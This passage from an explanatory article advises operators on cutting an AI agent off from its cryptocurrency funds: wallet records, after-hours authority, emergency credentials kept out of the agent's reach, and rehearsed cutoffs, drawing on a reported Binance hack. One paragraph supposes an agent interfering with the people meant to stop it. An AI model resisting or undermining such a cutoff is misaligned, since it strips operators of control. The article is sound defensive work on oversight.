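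Wallet records save the most time in the first hour. According to Mint, Binance's investigators had to compile a list of addresses with three tracing firms before the company approached the issuers. An operator can keep a similar list for its own agent: every address on every blockchain, the wallet company and login behind each one, whether anyone has exported a key, which permissions the agent has granted, and which companies supply its server and model. The list should also give the agent's normal daily cost and income, so that anyone can calculate how long its money would last.

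Somebody must also have the authority to act on this information at night. Binance lets its security and wallet teams respond to a hack without an executive's approval, and The Straits Times reports that they were already at work when the co-chief executive logged on. They did not prevent the loss, because most of the money left within about 20 minutes.

The emergency credentials should be on a machine that the agent cannot reach. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarizes Binance's report, which found that the attackers used an employee's computer and the company's internal AI tool to compromise two wallet engineers. The investigation did not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft, but an agent with access to the computers used by the people meant to stop it could interfere in a similar way.

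The thieves tested their program on Ethereum with a couple of dollars at a time. An operator can likewise rehearse a cutoff by giving a test agent $20 and asking a colleague who did not build it to cut it off using only the written records. The operator should time each step and then check whether the agent can still pay for anything. An issuer is unlikely to freeze an address for practice, so for that step the colleague can only confirm whom to contact and which documents are required.

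It is unclear whether any government or company has a complete plan for cutting an AI agent off from its money. Neither Marino and Juels nor Qu and colleagues describe one, though both papers discuss possible defences. This is weak evidence that no plan exists, since the papers mostly propose research and policy, and a wallet company or police force might not publish its procedures. Parts of a plan exist. Tether has a channel for police requests, Circle can suspend a user of its agent wallets, and the Beacon Network can warn exchanges about an address. An operator who needs all three today will probably have to contact each one separately.
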